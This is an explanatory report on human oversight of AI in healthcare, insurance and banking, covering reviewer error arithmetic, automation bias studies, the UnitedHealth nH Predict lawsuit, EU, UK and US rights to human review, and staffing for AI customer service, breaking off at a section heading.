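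At least one radiologist read every scan in both groups, so the trial can't show what would happen if the software worked alone. It does show that a clinic can greatly reduce human checking without missing more cancers. Two radiologists were no safer than one radiologist with software in this trial, although patients might expect them to be.

### How a reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers. Suppose an AI decides 100 cases and gets 5 wrong. The reviewer catches 3 of the 5 errors but wrongly overturns 4 of the 95 correct answers. The total is now

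5 − 3 + 4 = 6 errors

A reviewer can catch most of the AI's mistakes and still leave patients or borrowers, as a group, worse off than they would have been without the review.

The table varies the example. The "same reviewer" always catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 4.2% of correct answers (4 out of 95).

| Situation | AI errors per 100 | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
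|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| More cautious about overturning | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Approves everything | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Same reviewer, worse AI | 20 | 12 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| Same reviewer, better AI | 1 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to change by mistake. The same reviewer who nearly halves the errors of a poor system more than quadruples those of a very good one. A hospital that tested its review process on last year's software can't assume the process still helps.

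Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, though. Suppose the 5 original errors are missed tumours and the 4 new ones are false alarms that lead to unnecessary second scans. If a missed tumour does as much harm as ten false alarms, review reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 50 false alarms to 24, even though it raises the number of errors from 5 to 6. A bank could reason similarly if it thought a wrongful refusal was worse than a bad loan, but its shareholders might consider the bad loan worse.

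### Automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors because they come to expect the machine to be right and accept its output without enough checking. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation.

Over-reliance on software can develop gradually. Suppose a radiologist starts using software that is right about 95% of the time. At first she reads each scan before looking at the software's suggestion. She nearly always agrees with it, so she begins to read the suggestion first and then check the scan for whatever it mentions. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means writing an explanation. After a few months she looks closely only when something seems odd. If the software then wrongly labels a tumour harmless, nothing prompts her to look again.

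An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

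| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no figures for radiologists working without suggestions, so it can't show how much of each gap comes from good advice helping and how much from bad advice misleading. A simulated study of 223 health professionals included that baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

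The size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain. The fake product was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and radiologists who used such a poor tool every day would probably learn to distrust it. A more accurate product would mislead them less often but might also make them less alert.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no sign of automation bias in a trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients for specialist consultations. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost impossible to tell apart from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers take as evidence that doctors hadn't simply adopted its output. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

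### Lending and discrimination

An experiment for the European Commission tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a system the researchers had designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system's advice.

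This failure differs somewhat from the one in the mammography experiment. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) says the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", so they weren't approving everything the machine recommended. But they resisted the discriminatory system no more than the fair one, so the result is much the same for an applicant whom the AI has treated unfairly.

Discrimination is hard to see in a single file. Suppose software rejects applications from 30% of women and 20% of men with identical finances. An officer who reads one woman's application sees a borderline case, so the rejection seems reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A bank that wants to catch this kind of error needs a statistical audit of all its decisions, even if its officers read each file carefully.

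### Can a human judge exceptions?

The case for human judgement is stronger when the human has information that the software lacks. For example, an officer can learn that Ana missed her card payments because she was in hospital, but only if he has time to call her.

HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This is plausible, but a case study can't show how often loan officers' exceptions are right. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers had divided a task between humans and AI in advance. The average effect across the three was positive (+0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could be substantially negative.

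Discretion also lets an officer's prejudices affect decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that in the European experiment, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it. An officer who can make an exception for Ana can also make one for applicants who remind him of himself. On this evidence, British adults had reason both to worry that loan software would miss individual circumstances and to expect it to discriminate less than people do.

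### Nominal review in health insurance

An insurer can employ human reviewers without giving them enough time to review claims. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The software involved compared treatments with a list of approved diagnoses, so it was much simpler than current AI. A second or two might be enough to confirm that a plan never covers a certain test, but nobody can read a patient's file in that time.

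A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, another American insurer, concerns the use of software called nH Predict for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose for their government health coverage. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, alleges that patients paid premiums for a promised claims-review process, that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it, and that they wouldn't have paid as much if they had known. On this theory, human review is part of what customers buy, and an insurer that drops it without telling them owes them money.

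UnitedHealth denies that the software decides claims. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker’s, reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said the software helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. The company says its coverage decisions follow government criteria and the terms of each plan.

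The court hasn't yet decided the case. In February 2025 the judge allowed some of the claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Law360 also reports that in March 2026 he ordered the company to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. The order means the question is relevant to the case, but it doesn't imply that the answer is yes.

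The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began.

Nearly half of Americans want AI kept out of claims decisions even when a human reviews them. Their answer is reasonable if they imagine a reviewer who clicks through hundreds of refusals an hour, regardless of what the court decides about UnitedHealth.

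### Does a human signature create responsibility?

People want a human to be responsible partly so that someone has to explain and correct bad decisions. Whether a reviewer can do this depends on their authority. The officer who signs Ana's refusal didn't choose the software, set its threshold or decide how many files he has to clear a day. If the bank disciplines him for a wrong refusal but changes none of these, the next officer will make the same mistake.

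Legal responsibility can also come too late to help the patient. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, lists several plaintiffs who represent the estates of patients who have died. A judgment for the plaintiffs could compensate the families and change how the insurer works, but the patients needed someone to reconsider the refusal at the time.

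Being able to reach a human helps only people who know they have something to ask about. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) points out that people may not realise that an automated system has made a decision about them. Even those who do know may be too ill or too busy to complain. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims, and 10 of the patients appeal and 9 win, the insurer could advertise that its human reviewers side with 90% of patients who appeal, even though 91 wrong refusals still stand.

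### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Rules based on this assumption give the public a false sense of security and make it easier for an agency to adopt flawed software, because the agency can point to the human who checks it.

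Green adds that such rules shift blame from the agencies and vendors responsible for the software to the front-line staff who operate it. Where review happens only on request, the rules also leave the person affected to find and contest any mistake. In a later interview, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, he noted that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

He would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that any human oversight they propose works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

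Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people can't escape by going elsewhere, but the objection also applies to private companies. Although a bank's customer can try another lender, the promise of a human check attracts customers whether or not the check works. In the smartwatch experiment, patients trusted a device more when they read on its label that their own clinician had verified the results. The label didn't include how carefully the clinician had checked, so a clinic could gain the same trust by using a doctor who approves everything.

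Defenders of human oversight can accept Green's evidence on accuracy and still argue that oversight has other purposes. An appeal lets Ana submit the hospital letter that the software never saw, while a second review might only have an officer reread the same file. Accountability means that a person or company must explain the refusal to her. Consent matters even when the AI is better than the doctor. Patients may refuse a treatment that would help them, and a hospital that respects this has some reason to respect a patient's refusal to have software read her scan.

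These are good reasons for some kinds of oversight, but they don't justify a human signature on every decision. Ana can't give meaningful consent unless the clinic tells her about the AI and offers an alternative. An appeal won't help her much unless the person who hears it has time to read her letter and the power to reverse the refusal. Green's objection also applies to an appeal that almost nobody can use, because such an appeal, like the signature, mainly protects the bank.

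## When does the law entitle people to a human?

A customer in the European Union or the United Kingdom can usually demand that a person reconsider a loan application that software rejected. Americans usually have no such right, but in several US states only a doctor or another qualified clinician may deny a medical claim as unnecessary. Fewer places give customers a right to speak to a human agent about everyday problems. The strongest such right is in Spain, where companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply.

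An EU regulation applies directly to companies, while a directive requires governments to pass their own laws by a certain date. If a government is late, people generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank.

### Being told that AI is used

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of AI systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The rule covers a bank's chatbot and a clinic's automated phone line, but not software that reads scans, because patients never interact with it.

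The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers some of the less visible uses. An organisation that makes a fully automated decision with serious effects on someone must tell that person and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company has to explain how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

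In the United States, disclosure rules depend mostly on the state. California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay on the screen throughout. The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, as well as any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed.

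Since January 1, 2026, a broader rule in Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in a patient's care, even if the AI writes no messages. Utah's rule also covers shops and other businesses, but in most cases a company must disclose that it uses generative AI only if the customer clearly asks.

### Speaking to a person

The EU's clearest right to reach a human instead of a chatbot is in Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold online or by phone. Under Article 16d of the Council of the EU's text, a customer using a company's online tools can ask for a human before signing a contract. The preamble mentions chatbots and automated investment advice, and says the human help should be free and available during business hours. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied.

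National laws under this directive had to apply from June 19, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland's version lets people ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

Once a customer has signed, the right to a human applies only "in justified cases", such as a renewal or major difficulties, so a customer whose card payment failed may not qualify. Where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a product, those rules apply instead. Consumer loans have such rules, so someone choosing a loan may have a weaker right to a human than someone choosing a savings account.

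Spain's Ley 10/2025 covers ordinary customer service. It applies to basic services such as energy, water and transport, and to large companies in other sectors, which should include big private hospital groups. According to Spain's state gazette (BOE, 2025), a company may not use answering machines or similar tools as its only form of customer service. Customers can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat, and companies must answer 95% of these requests "on average" in under three minutes. This wording mixes a percentage with an average, so it doesn't clearly entitle any one caller to an answer in that time. A dissatisfied customer can also ask for a supervisor, and the company may not hang up because the wait is too long.

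The law took effect on December 28, 2025, but gave companies twelve months to adapt, as García Caballero and Muelas García (2026) explain in a guide for insurers. Under a separate rule, banks and insurers must also offer a human agent on any phone or electronic service line, but they only have to answer calls as soon as their staff and technology allow. The three-minute target therefore doesn't seem to apply to them, although the general law fills gaps in the financial rules and a court could disagree. Customers must file formal complaints against a bank in writing, not by phone.

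British banks have no equally specific duty. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires them to provide support that meets customers' needs. That may mean offering a human agent to someone who can't use a chatbot, but the Duty doesn't give every customer a right to speak to a human.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in June 2023 that chatbots could trap bank customers in "doom loops" with no way to reach a person. In August 2024 it announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a human agent by pressing a single button. It had not proposed the rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and its new leadership began shrinking the bureau.

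The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer anyone who asks to a human agent in the United States. It is still a bill, so it doesn't entitle customers to a human.

### Having a human review a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

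Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank could try to avoid it by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators say that a token check doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A second way to avoid Article 22 involved credit agencies. A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could have said its loan officer made the decision, the agency could have said the bank did, and the woman would have had no rights under Article 22 against either. The court didn't specify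 how strongly a lender has to rely on a score, so this can still be disputed.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, avoids much of this problem. Article 18, in the Council of the EU's version, applies whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an officer makes the final decision. The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant about the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

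Governments had to adopt these rules by November 20, 2025 and apply them a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Many were late, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, according to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Austria was one of them, but its law has since come into force on time, according to the retailers' association Handelsverband in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). The Commission gave Spain, also one of the 23, two more months on October 1, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported on November 21 that the November 20 date for applying the rules had passed without a Spanish law.

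The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. Since February 5, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally allowed companies to make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards, which are similar to the old ones, let people get information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

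The British act counts a decision as fully automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". That should include decisions by an officer who approves everything the system recommends, but the act doesn't define "meaningful", and ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify.

The UK kept stricter rules for sensitive data. A fully automated decision that uses any of it needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a reason of substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. The sensitive categories are health, genetic and biometric data, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, and sex life or sexual orientation. Financial data isn't included, so a bank can process salaries and debts under the looser rules, even though people may consider them as private as their health. Bank statements that show payments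 to a clinic or a union are harder to classify, because a lender whose software infers a person's health or union membership from them may be using sensitive data.

The two main US laws that protect people who are refused credit don't entitle them to have a person at the bank look at the application again. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and an applicant it turns down can get the specific reasons. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute any errors.

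### Making sure that the human can judge

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

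These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The new date for lending software is December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Even then, Article 14 won't give a borrower a personal right to a review, because it regulates how companies build the software. A borrower who wants an officer to reopen her case would still have to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

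For medical claims, some American states have stricter rules than the EU. California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Reviews as quick as those ProPublica reported at Cigna could hardly meet this standard.

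Since July 1, 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review claims for insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. These firms may still use software for administration and fraud detection.

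State insurance laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with insurance through a job are in such plans. Federal law lets these patients appeal a refusal of coverage, and the plan must then consult a suitably trained health professional if the refusal involved a medical judgement. Medicare Advantage plans, such as those in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, must have a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise review a refusal on medical grounds before they issue it.

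The EU has no equivalent rule that a doctor must make the decision. The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that sets prices for health insurance and software that public authorities use to decide who can get health care. The list doesn't mention private insurers' decisions on claims, so Article 14 may not cover them even after 2027.

### One refused loan and one refused medical claim

Suppose Ana's bank refuses her $10,000 loan because she missed two card payments while in hospital. Her private health insurer then refuses to pay for the two more weeks of rehabilitation her doctor recommended. What she can demand depends on where she lives.

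| Place | Refused loan | Refused medical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | An explanation and a human review, even if an officer took part | Human intervention, if the refusal was fully automated |
| Spain | Human intervention, if the refusal was fully automated | Human intervention, if the refusal was fully automated |
| UK | Human intervention, if no human was meaningfully involved | The same, with stricter limits on full automation |
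| California | The specific reasons for the refusal | A decision by a qualified clinician, then an outside review |

In Austria, Ana has the strongest rights over the loan. The credit directive doesn't allow lenders to judge people on their credit history alone, so she can object if the bank looked only at her missed payments. It also bars lenders from using health data when assessing borrowers. On a strict reading, the officer has to hear her explanation but can't consider her hospital letter. She would do better to provide recent payslips and bank statements showing that she can now repay. The officer can't approve the loan out of sympathy, because the directive allows lending only when the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

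The same letter could help her in the UK. If she uploads it and the bank's software uses it, the decision is based partly on health data, so the stricter rules apply. The bank then needs her explicit consent for all the data used in the decision, unless it has a public-interest reason. The bank may find it easier to have an officer decide.

In California, the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of late payments, which she already knew. She can dispute mistakes in her credit report, but the report is correct. The law doesn't require anyone at the bank to listen to her explanation.

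Her position is reversed for the medical claim. In California, a qualified clinician must have made the refusal, and if the insurer upholds it, she can ask for an independent medical review by doctors outside the company. In Austria and Spain, the GDPR gives health data extra protection, but if one of the insurer's employees seriously considered the claim, Article 22 gives her no right to a second opinion from a doctor or anyone else. The UK's rules on health data are similar, but a public-interest condition for insurance may let an insurer automate some claims without consent. Ana can take her complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and independent, but only after the insurer has had a chance to respond, usually up to eight weeks, which may be too late for rehabilitation she needs now.

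### What people want and what the law gives them

Most Americans who accept AI in their care want a human to check its work before it affects them. The European and British rights to human intervention mostly apply after a decision has been made, and only to people who ask. California's rule on medical claims is closer to what these Americans want, because a clinician has to act first, whether or not the patient asks.

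Most customers want to be able to reach a human agent for customer service, but neither the UK nor the US gives bank customers a general right to one. The EU directive grants this right mainly during the sale, but people most want a human when something has gone wrong, which is usually after they have signed the contract.

Disclosure laws also don't cover everything patients ask for, such as being told when AI makes a diagnosis or analyses a scan. AB 3030 covers messages, and requires no notice once a clinician has reviewed them. A Californian patient may therefore get the human review that most people say they want, but never learn that AI drafted the message about her results. These laws also give her no general right to have a doctor read her scan without AI, although most Americans want more say over its use in their care.

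Many Americans want no AI in decisions on insurance claims, and Texas law comes close to that. It bars insurers from using AI for medical refusals but lets them use it for approvals. Pew didn't ask about approvals and refusals separately, and some of the people who rejected AI in claims decisions might not mind software that could only approve claims.

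## How should clinics, insurers and banks use AI in customer service?

Contacts are safest to automate when a mistake does little harm, the customer is likely to notice it and somebody can undo it. A balance query meets all three conditions, while a refused medical claim may meet none. Many contacts fall in between because they combine steps that software does well with one or two that need a person. A clinic or bank can often split these contacts between software and staff.

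### Sorting contacts by risk

| Contact | Harm from a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Judgement needed | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | Usually small | Yes, if someone notices in time | Little | Full automation |
| Balance query | Small | Yes | None | Full automation |
| Prescription refill | Can be serious | Not always | Little, unless something has changed | AI with human review |
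| Test result | Can be serious | Not always | A lot if the result is abnormal | AI with human review, or a clinician first if abnormal |
| Suspected fraud | Large | Only if the bank acts fast | Some | Automatic card freeze, then a human agent |
| Hardship request | Large | Partly | A lot | Human agent first |
| Claim denial | Can be very large | Sometimes too late | A lot | Human agent first, with a clinician deciding |

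Deloitte, a consultancy, similarly recommends that banks give simple requests to AI and keep fraud, disputes, hardship, complaints and complex lending with human agents who use AI. Its 2026 survey covered only 100 bank customers and 30 executives in the United States, so the recommendation is professional advice more than a research finding.

A clinic could have a clinician approve every refill request, or only those where something has changed since the last refill. The second option saves far more time. But software can detect only changes in the patient's record, and a patient may have become pregnant or started another medicine without telling the clinic. To review only the requests where something has changed, the clinic needs its system to ask patients about such changes first.

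Patients who have to wait for a clinician to explain their test results may paste them into ChatGPT. A clinic could release normal results immediately, with explanations that a clinician has approved in advance, and have a clinician call patients whose results are worrying.

Dividing a customer contact into steps helps when a bank suspects fraud. Software should be able to freeze a card at three in the morning, since a thief can empty an account before the phone line opens. A wrongly frozen card is a nuisance, but the bank can unfreeze it. Deciding whether the customer or a thief made a $900 payment takes more judgement, and if the bank gets it wrong, the customer may lose the money.

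A borrower who asks for more time to pay needs a person with the authority to agree. The bank can still offer her a form or a chatbot for details she would be embarrassed to tell a person. Health insurers could let software approve treatment but leave refusals to clinicians. Several US states now require clinicians to make those refusals.

Any such table is limited because it is often unclear what kind of contact the service is handling. A patient may call to move an appointment because she can hardly breathe. The system has to assess risk throughout the conversation, even after the caller has chosen "appointments" from a menu.

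### Letting AI answer first

When AI answers first, customers with simple questions don't have to queue behind customers with difficult ones. An executive at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a system, said clinics and hospitals report that "up to 60 percent" of patient calls are about routine matters such as bookings, refills and opening hours (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). That figure is a maximum, and most clinics may be well below it.

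The arrangement is also useful when demand is very uneven. eHealth, an American health insurance agency, gets most of its calls during the Medicare enrolment period, which lasts about 54 days. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that eHealth uses an AI voice agent to screen callers first. Without the voice agent, eHealth would have to hire and train many people for less than two months' work.

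The main objection to AI in customer service is that it can keep customers from reaching a person. In a Gartner survey, 87% of customers considered access to a human agent essential. Gartner advises against making AI a compulsory first step for every issue, and suggests that AI should collect information and try to solve a problem only when its confidence is high. Gartner also found that, in their latest service contact, customers were about three times more likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT than the company's own chatbot. Someone who phones the bank may therefore have already tried one AI and not want to deal with another.

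### Letting AI assist a human agent

In the second arrangement, the customer talks to a person and the AI suggests what that person might say. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which analysed about 3 million chats by 5,172 support staff, most of them in the Philippines. They served customers of a large company that sells business software to small American firms. The assistant, based on GPT-3, suggested replies that only the staff could see and that they could edit or ignore.

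Staff received access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared changes in each person's work after they got access with changes in the work of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first. If they picked their best people, this could have exaggerated the effect, but the productivity gain remained when the researchers accounted for it.

| Outcome | Before the assistant | Effect of access |
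|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of problems solved | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction | Net score of 80 | No meaningful change |

With an AI assistant, less skilled staff solved 30% more problems per hour. Staff with two months' experience who used it did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. But the quality of conversations fell slightly for the most skilled staff.

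A bank or clinic can reasonably expect similar help for its new staff, but the study doesn't show that the help would be safe. A customer who gets the wrong fix for a software problem tries it and reports that it doesn't work, but a patient who gets wrong advice about a dose may not discover the mistake until it has harmed her. The study measured speed, solved problems and satisfaction, none of which would reliably reveal such errors. Regulated companies also have less freedom over what their staff say. A newer model than GPT-3 would probably make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to spot.

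A randomised trial at Alibaba's Taobao gives another reason for caution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 customer service staff with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify a problem by 7.9% and chat length by 1.1%, and customers gave slightly higher ratings. But it had no clear effect on the share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days, which was 38% across all chats.

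Taobao staff whose ratings had been in the top fifth before the trial got lower ratings with the AI assistant, and more of their customers came back. They handle several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant's suggestions. A hospital could avoid this by letting experienced nurses switch the assistant off.

Automation bias is a risk for these staff too. *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Commonwealth Bank of Australia recommends "beneficial friction" to prevent this. For instance, a bank might require staff to open the relevant policy before sending a suggested answer about fees. This would use up some of the time the assistant saves, so it makes more sense for answers that could do harm.

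### Letting the customer choose

A bank can also ask customers at the start whether they want AI or a human agent. This respects what people say they want, and it lets those who already know their problem is unusual go straight to a person. But many customers can't judge which option suits them. A patient with chest pain might choose the AI because it answers at once, so a clinic would have to override some choices for safety.

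Most people choose a human when neither option has a drawback, so free choice needs more staff than any other arrangement that lets AI answer some customers on its own. Lorikeet's survey suggested that showing the expected wait could change what people choose. An accurate estimate helps customers decide, but it also gives the bank an incentive to keep the wait long, because the bank saves money whenever a customer gives up on a human agent.

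Clinics, insurers and banks could sensibly have AI respond first to low-risk requests, as long as customers can switch to a person immediately, and have human agents with AI assistance handle hardship, disputes and refusals. Customers could choose between AI and a human agent in cases that are neither trivial nor dangerous, such as a question about insurance cover.

### When to pass a customer to a human agent

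An automated service needs rules for when to stop. Reasonable triggers include:

- The customer asks for a person, in any words.
- The customer mentions something dangerous, such as chest pain or a payment to a scammer.
- The request belongs to a category that needs judgement, such as hardship.
- The AI has failed once or twice, or has too little information to answer.
- The customer seems distressed, confused or under pressure from someone else.

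Clinics used such triggers before they had AI. At one Cleveland Clinic health centre, telephone operators work from a list of key words. Patients who mention chest pain, shortness of breath, loss of vision or severe abdominal pain go straight to a clinical hotline, and those with less urgent symptoms get a scheduled call from a nurse. The centre had found that some patients who needed attention sooner were waiting for call-backs.

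Software can follow the same list, but a fixed list would miss a patient who describes chest pain as an elephant sitting on her chest. A language model should recognize the symptom, though it may also flag someone who mentions that his father had a heart attack. In medicine it makes sense to accept many false alarms. If a clinic with 10,000 contacts a day sent an extra 5% of them to a person for 10 minutes each, it would need about 83 more staff hours a day. A large hospital might accept that for emergency symptoms, but it would not make sense for a bank to do it for every customer who sounds annoyed.

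### Passing on the conversation

Customers who reach a human agent often have to prove who they are and explain the problem again. Deloitte calls this the "repeat yourself" problem and advises banks to find exactly where information gets lost, such as in the transfer from the fraud team to the disputes team.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that a shop has charged her $900 twice. The human agent who takes over should be able to see that she has passed the security check, what she wants, what the chatbot told her and any receipt she uploaded. A short AI summary saves reading time, but it may leave out a detail or get one wrong, so the agent needs the full conversation as well. He can begin by saying, "I can see two charges of $900 on Tuesday. Is that right?" Ana can then correct him without starting again.

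In health care, some patients tell software things they wouldn't tell a nurse. The clinic should tell them before they start typing who may read the conversation, or ask before passing on the sensitive parts. Patients who found out later that other people had read it would have good reason to feel deceived.

Even perfect notes are of little use if the agent can only read Ana the refund policy and transfer her again.

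### How many staff escalation needs

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 contacts a day, AI answers them all first, and each case that reaches a human agent takes 10 minutes. The staff time needed is

contacts × (1 − share resolved by AI) × minutes per case / 60

If the AI resolves 60% of 10,000 cases, human agents handle the other 4,000, which takes about 667 hours at 10 minutes per case. If it resolves only 50%, they handle 5,000 cases, which takes about 833 hours, or 25% more staff time.

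The table gives a rough comparison of the three arrangements under the same assumptions. Its figures are based on the 15% gain in problems solved per hour from the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and on the assumption that half of customers would choose a human if asked.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|
| AI answers first and resolves 60% | 667 |
| AI answers first and resolves 50% | 833 |
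| Customer chooses, and AI resolves 60% of the contacts it gets | 1,167 |
| Human agents answer everyone, with AI assistance | 1,449 |
| Human agents answer everyone, without AI | 1,667 |

Waiting times can rise much faster than the staff time needed. Suppose the 4,000 cases arrive at random over a ten-hour day, or 400 an hour, and the bank has 75 people on duty. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centre queues, gives an average wait of about 15 seconds. If the share of enquiries resolved by AI falls to 57%, the average wait rises to nearly two minutes. At 50%, 500 cases arrive each hour but the 75 people can handle only 450, so the queue grows by 50 an hour until customers give up. A software update that makes the chatbot slightly worse could lengthen waits overnight, while hiring and training more staff would take months.

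A good handover could prevent the extra staff time. If the bank's notes cut each case from ten minutes to eight, staff could handle 5,000 cases in the 667 hours that 4,000 would otherwise take. Deloitte's advice to fix the handovers first therefore makes sense even for a bank that cares only about costs.

The example probably overstates how much staff time better AI would save, because the next cases it resolves are likely to be the easier ones. If AI resolution rose from 50% to 60% by removing 1,000 cases that took human agents only five minutes each, staff time would fall from 833 hours to 750, rather than 667. Agents would also have harder conversations all day, which may make them more difficult to retain.

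### Two companies that cut human service too far

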